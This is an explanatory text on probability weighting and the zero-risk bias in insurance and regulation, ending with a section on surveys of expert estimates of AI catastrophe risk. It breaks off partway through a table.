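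Each answer seems sensible, but together they violate expected utility theory. This is easiest to see if a draw from 100 numbered tickets determines the prize.

| Ticket drawn | Sure $1 million | Gamble with a 1% chance of nothing | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | Nothing | $1 million | Nothing |
| 2 to 11 | $1 million | $5 million | $1 million | $5 million |
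| 12 to 100 | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option she picks, so they give her no reason to prefer either. The other 11 tickets are identical in the two choices. So if she takes the sure million, she should also take the 11% chance of $1 million.

The algebra gives the same result. Let the utility of winning nothing be zero. If she prefers the sure million, then

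u($1m) > 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.10 × u($5m).

Subtracting 0.89 × u($1m) from both sides gives

0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m).

But if she prefers the 10% chance of $5 million in the second choice, then 0.10 × u($5m) > 0.11 × u($1m). The two inequalities can't both be true, so no utility function, however risk-averse, can explain both choices.

Kahneman and Tversky found the pattern with much smaller sums. When 72 people chose between 2,400 pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, 82% took the sure sum. With the 66% chance of 2,400 removed from both options, 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. In all, 61% made both choices.

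Allais thought such choices could be reasonable. Someone who turned down a sure million and won nothing might count her disappointment at giving it up as part of the outcome. Winning nothing would then be worse in the first choice than in the second, and the contradiction would disappear. This defence is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because one could explain almost any choice by assuming a suitable feeling.

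Certainty seems to increase both the appeal of a gain and the aversion to a loss. Kahneman and Tversky asked participants to choose between a sure loss of 3,000 pounds and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, and 92% took the gamble. When both probabilities were a quarter as large, 58% preferred a 25% chance of losing 3,000 to a 20% chance of losing 4,000. An insurance premium is a sure loss, so the appeal of insurance must come from removing the risk of a larger one.

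### The last bullet

The economist Richard Zeckhauser imagined a person who must play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver but can pay to have one bullet removed. Most people feel they would pay more to remove the only bullet than to go from four bullets to three, although the chance of death falls by about 17 percentage points either way.

Under expected utility theory, she has no reason to pay more to remove the last bullet, and sometimes has a reason to pay less. The online essay *Zeckhauser's roulette* describes an argument by Zeckhauser and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey that removing one bullet of four is worth exactly as much as removing both of two, if she has no heirs and money is worthless to her after she dies.

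To see why, let death have a utility of 0 and survival with all her money a utility of 1. With four bullets, her expected utility is 2/6. Removing one raises her chance of survival to 3/6, so she can pay until survival has a utility of 2/3, since 3/6 × 2/3 = 2/6. With two bullets, her expected utility is 4/6. Removing both makes survival certain, so she can again pay until survival has a utility of 2/3.

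She should pay less if the gun holds one bullet, only until survival is worth 5/6 as much to her as it was before she paid. With four bullets she will probably die, so she has less reason to save her money.

A weighting curve that is steep near zero can explain why removing the last bullet feels more valuable than going from four bullets to three. Under the 1992 formula for losses, the first change lowers the decision weight of death by about 23 percentage points and the second lowers it by about 11.

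A separate liking for certainty would produce the same feeling, but the two explanations differ on cuts that bring a risk close to zero without eliminating it. Under the 1992 curve, cutting a risk from 51% to 50% removes about 0.6 points of weight, from 2% to 1% removes 2.3, and from 1% to zero removes 4.0. Someone who just likes certainty would pay extra only for the final cut.

In 2021, Elif Incekara-Hafalir, Eungsik Kim and Jack Stecher added to Allais's choices a pair of gambles in which neither option was certain, but only one could pay nothing. They found that people avoided the chance of getting nothing but showed no significant preference for certainty itself. The cumulative version of prospect theory can account for this, because it gives extra weight to an unlikely worst outcome even when the alternative is also a gamble.

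### Insurance that might not pay

Kahneman and Tversky also asked 95 Stanford students to imagine that they were undecided about buying ordinary insurance. They then asked whether the students would buy what they called probabilistic insurance, at half the ordinary premium. After a loss, there was a 50% chance that the owner would pay the other half and receive full cover, and a 50% chance that the insurer would refund the payment and cover nothing. Eighty percent of the students refused it.

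A risk-averse person should accept. Let the uninsured loss have a utility of 0 and her present wealth a utility of 1. If the chance of loss is p and she is undecided about paying the full premium, her wealth after paying it must have a utility of 1 − p. Because her utility curve flattens as wealth rises, paying half the premium leaves her with a utility of at least 1 − p/2. The new policy's expected utility is therefore at least

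(1 − p) × (1 − p/2) + (p/2) × (1 − p) = 1 − p,

so it is at least as good as the ordinary policy.

Real insurers that fail to pay don't usually refund the premium. In *Probabilistic Insurance* (1997), Wakker, Thaler and Tversky therefore tested a more realistic version. They asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a $125,000 house with a 1 in 200 chance of a fire each year. The median student would pay up to $700 for full cover, a little above the fair premium of $625. The students then considered a policy with a 1% chance, decided at random, that the insurer would not pay after a fire. The median student would pay at most $500 for this policy.

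The flaw costs the owner an expected $6.25 a year, but the students wanted $200 off. Wakker and colleagues calculate that someone with logarithmic utility who would pay $700 for full cover should pay about $693 for the flawed policy. They tried 20 utility functions, some of them extremely risk-averse, and none implied a discount of more than 1.4%, because risk aversion raises the value of both policies. The flawed policy removes 99% of the chance of an uninsured fire, so it should be worth about 99% as much.

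A group of 75 money managers, asked about an international investment, wanted a 25% discount for the same 1% flaw. In another survey, 57 business students priced two insurance policies, one certain to pay 99% of any claim and the other with a 99% chance of paying in full. The median student would pay 95% of the standard price for the first but only 50% for the second, although both pay the same on average. The students evidently disliked the chance of getting nothing. All of these questions were hypothetical.

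Wakker and colleagues attribute the discounts to the weighting curve. Under Prelec's formula, a 1 in 200 chance of an uninsured fire has a weight of 5.2%, and the 1 in 20,000 chance that remains under the flawed policy has a weight of 1.2%. About 23% of the original weight therefore remains, which implies a price of about $541. Under the 1992 formula, only about 4% remains, which implies a price of about $670. The students' answers therefore fit a very steep curve, but they could also reflect something else, such as distrust of an insurer that says it might not pay.

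Every insurance policy is probabilistic to some extent, since insurers can go bankrupt and most policies exclude events such as war. Buyers seem to accept these gaps as long as nobody draws attention to them.

### Fewer poisonings per bottle

For *An investigation of the rationality of consumer valuations of multiple health risks* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1987), interviewers showed more than 1,500 shoppers in Greensboro, North Carolina, a realistic but fictitious insecticide or toilet bowl cleaner. They told each shopper that their current product caused two kinds of injury, each at a rate of 15 per 10,000 bottles. The shoppers then stated how much more they would pay for safer versions. The table shows the average value they placed on each successive reduction in both risks.

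| Injuries of each kind per 10,000 bottles | Insecticide, no young children | Insecticide, young children | Toilet cleaner, no young children | Toilet cleaner, young children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 15 to 10 | $1.04 | $1.84 | $0.65 | $0.99 |
| From 10 to 5 | $0.34 | $0.54 | $0.19 | $0.24 |
| From 5 to 0 | $2.41 | $5.71 | $0.83 | $0.99 |

Standard theory implies that each further reduction should be worth slightly less, partly because the shopper has already spent some money. The second reduction was worth less than the first, but the last was worth four to eleven times as much as the second. Between 59% and 75% of shoppers in each group valued the last reduction more than the one before it.

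A smooth weighting curve doesn't fit these answers well. Under the 1992 formula, the second reduction should be worth about 20% more than the first, and the last about 65% more than the second. Shoppers behaved more as if they would pay one sum for a safer product and a larger sum for a completely safe one, caring little how much safer it was. This resembles the idea that people sort risks into categories and respond mainly when a risk moves from one category to another.

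The shoppers also gave unusual answers when the question didn't involve zero risk. When interviewers described a version with one more injury of each kind per 10,000 bottles, 77% of insecticide users without young children said they would not buy it at any discount.

### Two landfills

Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, tested whether people would accept more total harm in order to eliminate one risk. They mailed a questionnaire to judges, legislators, environmentalists, economists, oil and chemical executives, and experts on waste policy. It described a landfill that causes eight cases of cancer a year in a city of 2 million people, and another that causes four a year in a city of 1 million. Respondents ranked three ways of spending a limited budget. Half of them saw this version:

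| Clean-up plan | Cases left in the larger city | Cases left in the smaller city | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly clean both sites | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Completely clean the smaller city's site | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Concentrate on the larger city's site | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The complete clean-up prevented the fewest cases, but 42% of respondents ranked it above at least one of the other plans. Only 11% ranked it best. In the other version, all three plans prevented six cases, and 18% ranked the complete clean-up best.

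The 42% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because random ranking would have led about two thirds of respondents to put the complete clean-up first or second. Some respondents may have answered carelessly or failed to add up the cases. Response rates were also low, ranging from 9% to 45% across the groups. Still, experts and economists showed the bias least, which Baron and colleagues attribute to their training.

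People who think in proportions may also favor the complete clean-up. Eliminating four cases out of four is a 100% reduction, while eliminating five out of eight is only 63%. On this view, the preference for zero risk is the extreme case of a general tendency to judge a program by the share of a problem it solves.

### When zero is worth more

Paying extra to eliminate a risk entirely can be sensible if doing so brings other benefits. A partly cleaned landfill may need test wells and inspections for decades, but a fully cleaned one doesn't. If monitoring costs $200,000 a year, the city should count that saving when comparing the plans. An insecticide buyer might also value being able to stop taking precautions. But savings on monitoring can't explain the discounts for probabilistic insurance, since homeowners have nothing to monitor.

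Distrust of the numbers may also explain why shoppers pay more to reach zero, depending on what they suspect. If a shopper thinks that companies report only a quarter of all injuries, she will believe that a cut from 10 reported injuries to 5 prevents 20 injuries, and that a cut from 5 to zero prevents another 20. Both cuts become more valuable to her, but her distrust gives her no reason to pay more for the second. If she instead suspects that any product containing the poison causes 10 injuries that nobody reports, she will believe that the first cut still prevents 5 but that removing the poison prevents 15, which is a good reason to pay more for zero. We can't tell from the shoppers' prices how many of them thought this way.

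Relief from worry is also a benefit. If each of the million people in the smaller city would pay $10 a year to stop worrying about the landfill, that relief is worth $10 million a year. This might justify accepting one more case of cancer across the two cities. But the larger city would have three or four more cases than under the other plans, and only the smaller city's residents would stop worrying.

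Viscusi and colleagues also asked for prices that partly test this explanation. Insecticide users without young children would pay $2.05 to eliminate only inhalation poisonings, $1.85 to eliminate only skin poisonings and $3.78 to eliminate both. If they were paying mainly to stop worrying about the bottle, they should pay much more for eliminating both than the sum of the separate prices, because the bottle is still dangerous if only one risk is removed. Instead, they would pay slightly less than the sum, which is $3.90. People may worry about each injury separately, but they seem to pay to eliminate one risk even when the product remains unsafe.

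Removing one source of a harm also seldom reduces the total risk of that harm to zero. Roughly 1 American in 200 is diagnosed with cancer each year. The landfill causes 4 cases per million residents, so cleaning it completely would hardly change anyone's chance of getting cancer.

### The Delaney Clause

In 1958, the US Congress passed the Delaney Clause, a zero-risk rule that prohibits regulators from approving any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. Scientists at the time could not reliably estimate small cancer risks, so one advantage of a flat ban was that companies could not win approval with a reassuring estimate that nobody could check.

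In practice, though, "zero" meant less than chemists could detect. Instruments that once measured parts per million later measured parts per billion or less. Regulators then found traces of carcinogens in food that had passed as free of them, so the law became stricter even when the food had not changed. Regulators had to spend more effort on tiny risks, which left less for larger ones.

The Food and Drug Administration tried to make an exception for trivial risks by approving two cosmetic dyes whose lifetime cancer risks it estimated at no more than 1 in 9 million and 1 in 19 billion. In 1987, a federal appeals court ruled in *Public Citizen v. Young* that a matching clause for color additives allowed no such exception. Even if all of the roughly 240 million Americans alive then had used the second dye, the chance of it causing a single case of cancer would have been about 1%, according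 to the estimate.

The rule could increase the total risk. In the same year, the National Research Council described a "Delaney paradox" in which the ban could keep a new pesticide off the market while farmers went on using older, more dangerous ones. Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause in 1996 and instead required a reasonable certainty of no harm. The clause still applies to food additives and dyes. In January 2025, the FDA cited it when revoking approval for the dye Red No. 3, which causes cancer in male rats through a mechanism the agency says does not occur in humans.

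### Half of a large risk or all of a small one

Suppose a chemical company can afford only one repair at each of its plants. A faulty valve has a 10% chance each year of causing a $1 million accident, and repairing it would cut the chance to 5%. A storage tank has a 1% chance of causing an equally bad accident, and replacing it would eliminate that risk. Repairing the valve would lower the expected loss by $50,000 a year, and replacing the tank would lower it by $10,000.

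A manager who follows the 1992 weighting curve would still choose the valve, but would value it only about one and a half times as much as the tank. Under Prelec's curve, the manager would choose the tank. If the company has 100 such plants, repairing the valves would prevent an average of five accidents a year, while replacing the tanks would prevent one.

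## Overinsurance of small and salient losses

American airports once had machines that sold life insurance for a single flight. *Flight Insurance and the Theory of Choice* (Eisner and Strotz, 1961) argues that expected utility theory can't justify buying it if ordinary life insurance is available at a better price.

Suppose a traveler wants her children to receive $100,000 if she dies. If her chance of dying on a flight is 1 in a million, the expected payout of a policy covering that flight is 10 cents, so a $2 policy costs 20 times its expected payout. If her chance of dying from any cause this year is 1 in 1,000, and a life insurer charges 50% more than the expected payout, a year of life insurance costs $150, or about 41 cents a day. It covers death from a heart attack as well as a crash.

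Her children need the money equally in both cases. If she would pay 20 times the fair price to give them $100,000 after a crash, she should be eager to buy more life insurance at one and a half times the fair price. Once she has as much as she wants at that price, the flight policy is poor value. It makes more sense for someone whom life insurers turn down because of bad health.

Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions*, asked people to imagine flying to London and say what they would pay for $100,000 of life insurance. Different people priced different policies. On average, they offered $14.12 for cover against death from terrorism, $10.31 for death from mechanical failure unrelated to terrorism, and $12.03 for death from any cause.

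A policy that covers any reason pays whenever the terrorism policy would, and in other cases too, so it can't be worth less. The $2 difference is small, and nobody saw both policies, so it could be partly due to chance. A better comparison is between the broader policy and the two narrow ones together, for which people offered a total of $24.43, about twice as much.

Probability weighting might explain why people offer so much for flight insurance. If the chance of death is 1 in a million, the 1992 formula implies a maximum price of about $2, and Prelec's implies about $190. But neither formula can explain why people offered the most for terrorism cover, because both give more weight to death for "any reason", which is more probable. The word "terrorism" probably brings a scene to mind, while "any reason" doesn't. That could lead people to neglect the probability or to overestimate it, and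 we can't tell which from these hypothetical offers.

### A hundred dollars for a lower deductible

People also spend too much on insurance against undramatic losses. Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, studied the deductibles that homeowners chose at one American insurance company. The largest group chose a deductible of $500 instead of $1,000. They paid about $100 more a year for the lower deductible, and only about 4% of them made a claim in a given year.

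One such customer has a 4.3% chance of a claim each year. The lower deductible saves her $500 if she makes a claim, so the extra cover has an expected value of 0.043 × $500 = $21.50 a year. She pays $100 a year for it, almost five times the fair price. Over 30 years, she will pay $3,000 in extra premiums and can expect to get back about $645. She would need six claims in that time to break even.

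Sydnor found that only implausibly strong risk aversion could explain such choices. A customer with $250,000 would need a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 560 for the $500 deductible to be worth $100 to her. Someone that averse to risk would turn down a coin toss that cost her $320 on tails, even if heads paid a billion dollars.

The result is less extreme for people with little money to spare. If the customer has only $5,000 and can't borrow, a coefficient of about 10 is enough. That is still high, and many homeowners could find $500 in an emergency.

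### Weights estimated from insurance choices

A purchase like this can have several causes at once. *Valuing insurance against small probability risks* (2024), a meta-analysis, considers three reasons people might value insurance above or below its fair premium: mistaken beliefs, probability weighting and a value function that flattens for large losses.

The economists Levon Barseghyan, Francesca Molinari, Ted O'Donoghue and Joshua Teitelbaum (2013) tried to separate distorted probabilities from ordinary risk aversion. They studied 4,170 households that had bought home insurance and two kinds of car insurance from the same company. They predicted each household's chance of a claim from its past claims and other characteristics, and they knew the price of every deductible it could have chosen.

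A single choice isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose a driver with a 5% chance of a claim will pay exactly $50 to lower her deductible from $1,000 to $500, twice the fair price. She might be risk-neutral but give the claim a weight of 10%, or she might weight it correctly and be risk-averse.

The most she would pay to cut her deductible further, from $500 to $250, would help to show whether she is giving the claim a weight of 10% or is risk-averse. If she gives it that weight, she will pay $25, because the cut is half as large. If she is risk-averse instead, she will pay only about $18, because the remaining loss is smaller and frightens her less. Researchers can estimate both influences by comparing many households that face different prices and risks.

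Insurance prices vary enough to make this possible. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (2019) uses data on the same three kinds of policy from an American insurer. For each kind, the 99th percentile of the premium for a $500 deductible was more than ten times the 1st percentile. Premiums correlated only weakly with households' predicted claim rates (0.11 to 0.38).

Barseghyan and colleagues concluded that distorted probabilities explained the choices better than risk aversion alone. The table compares their estimated weights with those from the 1992 formula and from a model of loss aversion.

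| Chance of a claim | Weight estimated from insurance choices | Weight from the 1992 formula | Weight from loss aversion alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 6% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 10% | 16% | 17% | 21% |

The estimates are close to a curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to 25 students' answers. But customers who merely overestimated the chance of a claim would produce the same figures.

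We also can't extend the estimates to disasters. Each weight in the second column is six percentage points above the true probability. If the same gap held at 1 in 1,000, the couple by the river would give a flood a weight of 6.1% and pay about $12,200 a year to insure against a $200,000 loss, but they turned down cover at about $200.

The estimated weights also don't fully explain Sydnor's results. A weight of about 10% makes his customer's extra cover worth roughly $50, half of what she paid. Explaining the rest would still require a coefficient of risk aversion of about 260. But the two studies looked at customers of different companies, who may have had different habits.

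### Loss aversion

The last column of the table uses a model by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which people compare each outcome with what else might have happened. If a loss hurts λ times as much as an equal gain pleases, an uninsured loss with probability p gets a weight of

p × [1 + (λ − 1)(1 − p)].

With λ = 2.25, this is a little more than twice the probability for any unlikely loss. But the weights estimated from insurance choices are four times the probability when it is 2% and only 1.6 times when it is 10%. Barseghyan and colleagues likewise concluded that loss aversion alone could not explain their results.

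Loss aversion could have a larger effect if people experience the deductible as a loss but treat the premium as ordinary spending. Sydnor's customer would then value her extra cover at 2.25 × 10% × $500, or about $113, which would explain why she paid $100. If the value function also flattens for larger losses, as in the 1992 model, she would value the cover at only about $77, less than she paid.

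Jaspersen and colleagues tested a version of this model in an experiment on insurance choices. The model predicted that people would insure 74% of a possible loss on average, but they insured only 47%. It may still describe some buyers.

### Menus, agents and misunderstandings

A low deductible reveals a customer's attitude to risk only if she considered the alternatives. Some customers may pick a middle option, or choose between the two that an agent mentions. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) finds that expected utility theory with low risk aversion can explain households' choices of car insurance deductible, but only if more than three in four households considered just some of the available deductibles.

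This undermines the argument that low deductibles prove strong risk aversion or distorted probabilities, but it doesn't establish what people's attitudes to risk are. Once researchers allow for not knowing which options each household was choosing from, a wide range of attitudes fits the data. Among households with low insurance scores, the average amount they would pay above the fair price to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000 could be anywhere from $21 to $273.

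Sales agents have limited ways to push a low deductible. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) explains that American insurers need state approval for their rates and that agents can't depart from them, so an agent can't discount the low-deductible policy. He can still recommend it, but if he earns a 10% commission, selling Sydnor's customer the extra cover brings him only $10.

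The default option may matter more. Johnson and colleagues describe two states that offered drivers a cheaper policy with a limited right to sue after an accident. In New Jersey, drivers got the cheaper policy unless they asked for the full right to sue, and about 20% did. In Pennsylvania, drivers got the full right unless they gave it up, and about 75% kept it. Drivers in the two states probably didn't differ that much in how much they valued the right to sue.

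People may also misjudge what a deductible costs them. Johnson and colleagues described one car insurance policy with a $1,000 premium and a $600 deductible, and another with a $1,600 premium and a $600 rebate at the end of the year, minus any claims. Under either policy, a driver with no claims pays $1,000 and a driver with one large claim pays $1,600. The rebate policy is slightly worse because the insurer holds the driver's $600 for up to a year. Yet 68% of people said they would accept the rebate policy, compared with 44% for the policy with the deductible.

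Health insurance provides the clearest evidence of misunderstanding. If an employee pays $600 more a year in premiums to lower her deductible by $500, and the plans are otherwise the same, she loses at least $100 whether she stays healthy or falls ill. The expensive plan is a dominated option, so neither risk aversion nor any belief about her health can justify it.

Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor (2017) studied 23,894 employees of a large American company that offered many such plans. Most employees chose a dominated plan, and the excess cost averaged about 24% of their premiums. In follow-up experiments, simplifying the menu did not solve the problem, which seemed to come mainly from a poor understanding of insurance. A researcher who assumed that these employees understood their options would conclude that they were extraordinarily afraid of illness.

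This weakens any estimate of probability weights that depends on people understanding what they buy. It doesn't prove that buyers of home insurance are equally confused, because paying an extra $100 for a $500 deductible is not a dominated option.

### Extended warranties

The couple's phone warranty is hard to explain by weighting alone. It cost $160 and covered a 1 in 10 chance of losing $790. Under the 1992 model, they would pay at most about $106. With a weight of 16%, the figure estimated from insurance choices, they would pay up to about $126. Without any weighting, the warranty would be worth its price only if they believed the chance was at least 20%.

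José Miguel Abito and Yuval Salant studied extended warranties for electronics and concluded that buyers overestimated how often products fail, and so were willing to pay more for the warranties. If this is the main reason people buy them, a label showing the true failure rate should reduce warranty sales.

*High Stakes Decision Making* (2012) cites an experiment by Christian Schade and Howard Kunreuther in which many people bid nothing for a warranty, apparently because they thought a loss was too unlikely to worry about. Shops may sell many warranties at a high price even if most customers refuse them, because they only need to sell to those who overestimate the risk or especially dislike it.

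Some evidence from a similar market also goes against overweighting. In *A Micro-Econometric Analysis of Risk-Aversion and the Decision to Self-Insure*, Cicchetti and Dubin studied about 10,000 telephone customers who could insure against trouble with the lines in their homes. The customers' choices were consistent with expected utility theory, and Cicchetti and Dubin did not detect any overweighting of small probabilities.

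Customers paid about 45 cents a month for cover against repairs that cost about $55 each, though the expected repair cost was about 26 cents a month. For risk aversion to explain this purchase, someone with $250,000 would need a coefficient of risk aversion above 4,000. A better explanation may be that the extra 19 cents a month seemed a small price for not having to find and pay a repairer.

### From laboratory gambles to insurance

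If a stable attitude to risk drove all these purchases, a person's choices between gambles should predict how much insurance she buys. In an experiment that Jaspersen and colleagues published in 2022, models fitted to people's choices between gambles predicted their insurance choices less accurately than random guesses did. Each person could lose $3 of the $5 they had earned.

People who scored one standard deviation higher on risk aversion, loss aversion or probability weighting bought only about 4% more cover. A separate measure of how much people valued certainty had no detectable relation to what they bought.

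The models failed partly because they exaggerated the effect of price. A simple expected utility model implied that people would respond to the price about six times as strongly as they did. The models with probability weighting also predicted that people would buy more cover against unlikely losses, but they bought less.

This might mean only that people treat insurance differently from lotteries. So the researchers fitted a model with both risk aversion and probability weighting to some of each person's insurance choices, and used it to predict the rest. Its predictions were better than those of the models based on lotteries, but worse than assuming that each person would always buy her own average amount.

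People were consistent when the risks were similar. At the same markup, the amount of cover they bought against a 5% chance of loss correlated at 0.71 with the amount they bought against a 10% chance, but at most at about 0.1 with the amount for a 70% chance. Someone who buys plenty of cover against likely losses is therefore not especially likely to insure against unlikely ones. The stakes were tiny, so these results may not apply to insuring a house. Still, they make it risky to infer how people will treat a disaster from the deductibles they choose.

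### Bicycles and floods

Customers in the study of bicycle and flood insurance could buy both from the same insurer. This rules out some explanations for why more of them insured their bicycles, such as the effort of finding a new company for flood cover.

Browne and colleagues also found that wealthier customers were more likely to buy both kinds of cover. The evidence was mixed on whether customers at greater risk bought more. If people chose carefully based on expected loss, we would expect a clearer relationship.

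The comparison is imperfect because some customers may have lived on high ground, where flood cover is worth little, and others may have expected government help after a flood. The insurer may also have charged a larger markup for one kind of cover. Even so, risk-averse customers facing similar prices would do the opposite, because losing a bicycle hardly affects a homeowner's wealth.

The table shows what each mechanism predicts if people act on it alone and insurance costs somewhat more than the expected loss.

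| Mechanism | Low deductible, warranty or bicycle cover | Flood cover | Flight insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk aversion | Rarely buys | Buys | Doesn't buy if life insurance is cheaper |
| Smooth weighting curve | Buys at a modest markup | Buys even at a large markup | Buys |
| Neglect threshold | Considers buying | Ignores the risk | Ignores the risk |
| Reliance on recent experience | Buys after a theft or breakage | Buys mainly after a flood | Rarely buys |
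| Emotion | Buys if the item matters to her | Buys only if she pictures a flood | Buys if she pictures a crash |
| Wish for a policy that pays out | Buys | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy |

No mechanism in the table predicts that the same person will buy a warranty and flight insurance but refuse flood cover, unless we add assumptions about what she has experienced or pictured. A neglect threshold explains why she ignores floods, but it should also make her ignore plane crashes, which are much less likely. Emotion can explain the difference, since boarding a plane makes people think of crashes, while little reminds them of floods in a dry year.

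A combination of mechanisms is more plausible. People must first notice a risk, which they may do because it happens often, because they can picture it or because a shop assistant asks about it. They then tend to overestimate or overweight its probability and pay too much for insurance. This account fits all three purchases, but it is flexible enough to fit many other patterns. A good test would be to remind a random selection of customers about floods and see whether they then paid more than the fair price or just began to buy at reasonable prices.

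A price increase can also draw people's attention to the price rather than the risk. Collier, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Household Take-up of Subsidized Insurance*, studied flood insurance customers in the United States whose heavily subsidized premiums went up. About a quarter of them canceled, although the insurance still cost less than the expected loss. Cancellations closely followed periods of negative media coverage of the price increase. These customers had already noticed the danger of floods, so a neglect threshold doesn't easily explain why they left. They may have canceled because they felt they were getting a bad deal.

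The earlier study of 100,000 households showed that people with flood insurance often choose low deductibles. They can therefore spend too much on insuring small losses while leaving part of a large loss uncovered.

The couple by the river could correct both errors without spending more. Suppose the phone warranty lasts one year, and they also pay $100 a year to keep their home insurance deductible at $500 instead of $1,000. If they accepted the higher deductible and skipped the warranty, they would save $260, which is more than the $200 fair premium for flood cover. They would take on about $100 a year in expected small losses. If they could buy flood cover at the fair price, the premium would equal the expected flood damage they now bear, so they would be about $160 a year better off on average, and a flood could no longer take most of what they own.

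## How estimates of AI catastrophe are elicited and distorted

Researchers have no past AI catastrophes to count, so they ask people to estimate the probability of one. Most published estimates lie between a fraction of a percent and tens of percent. They vary with who answers and with the outcome and time period in the question. Sometimes they vary just because researchers ask for the number in a different way.

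### Estimates from late 2024 to September 2026

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the survey in more detail. In December 2024, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and about 10% replied.

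In one question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Other respondents answered one of two similar questions, and across all three versions, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more and 26% at 25% or more. The first question had no deadline. It also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them, so the answers aren't estimates of human extinction alone.

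The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, asked its panel of AI experts a different question between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gives an AI catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

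To get an overall estimate from these figures, we also need the chance of each scenario. Someone who gave rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance would put the risk by 2100 at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%.

The Institute had earlier asked its panel of experts to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched reality. Their average answer was 23%. The Institute's report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* notes that the Institute later corrected the wording. The predicted share can differ from the probability, because an expert who expects 23% of her colleagues to choose the rapid scenario should answer 23% even if she is sure that those colleagues will be wrong.

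People who work on reducing AI risk give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People rarely choose this work if they think the risk is negligible, so the survey reflects the beliefs of this community, not those of AI researchers in general.

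Several employees of AI companies gave estimates of the risk in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) adds that Hubinger considered current risks low and was describing a future without proper safeguards.

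*Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, SMARTmania's Czech report on a series of filmed interviews, gives two more estimates. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared it to a coin toss. The interviewers found participants through their own contacts and acknowledge that safety team members are overrepresented.

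Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave his often-quoted figure of 10–20% in December 2024, before this debate. It covered the following thirty years.

| When | Who answered | Outcome and period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | AI researchers published at leading venues | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 10% |
| December 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton | Extinction within thirty years | 10–20% |
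| February 2026 | 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
| May–June 2026 | AI experts on a forecasting panel | AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow | Median 2% |
| May–June 2026 | The same panel | AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 is rapid | Median 10% |
| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger | Extinction within ten years | More than 10% |

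Four of these rows give a figure of 10%, but it means something different in each. Hubinger's is the most alarming. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, which would total about 54% by 2100 if the yearly risk stayed the same. The researchers' 10% covers all of the future and includes outcomes that people would survive.

Lists of famous people's estimates usually leave out which outcome each number refers to and over what period. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces a list that runs from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It gives 46% for Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback. Christiano gave that number in 2023 as the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance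 that most humans die in that period at 20%, including deaths that AI didn't directly cause.

### The 2022 tournament

The best-known attempt to get careful estimates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on particular dangers and superforecasters, people selected for their record of accuracy on short-range questions. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, where they wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade those who disagreed. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 humans remaining alive.

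Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. The organizers also surveyed 912 college graduates, who had not taken part in the discussions.

In a follow-up, the organizers asked people from the graduate sample the question in a different form. They first listed ten events with known chances, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The graduates then answered by filling in X in "1 in X".

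| Respondents and format | AI extinction by 2100, median | Extinction from any cause by 2100, median |
|---|---|---|
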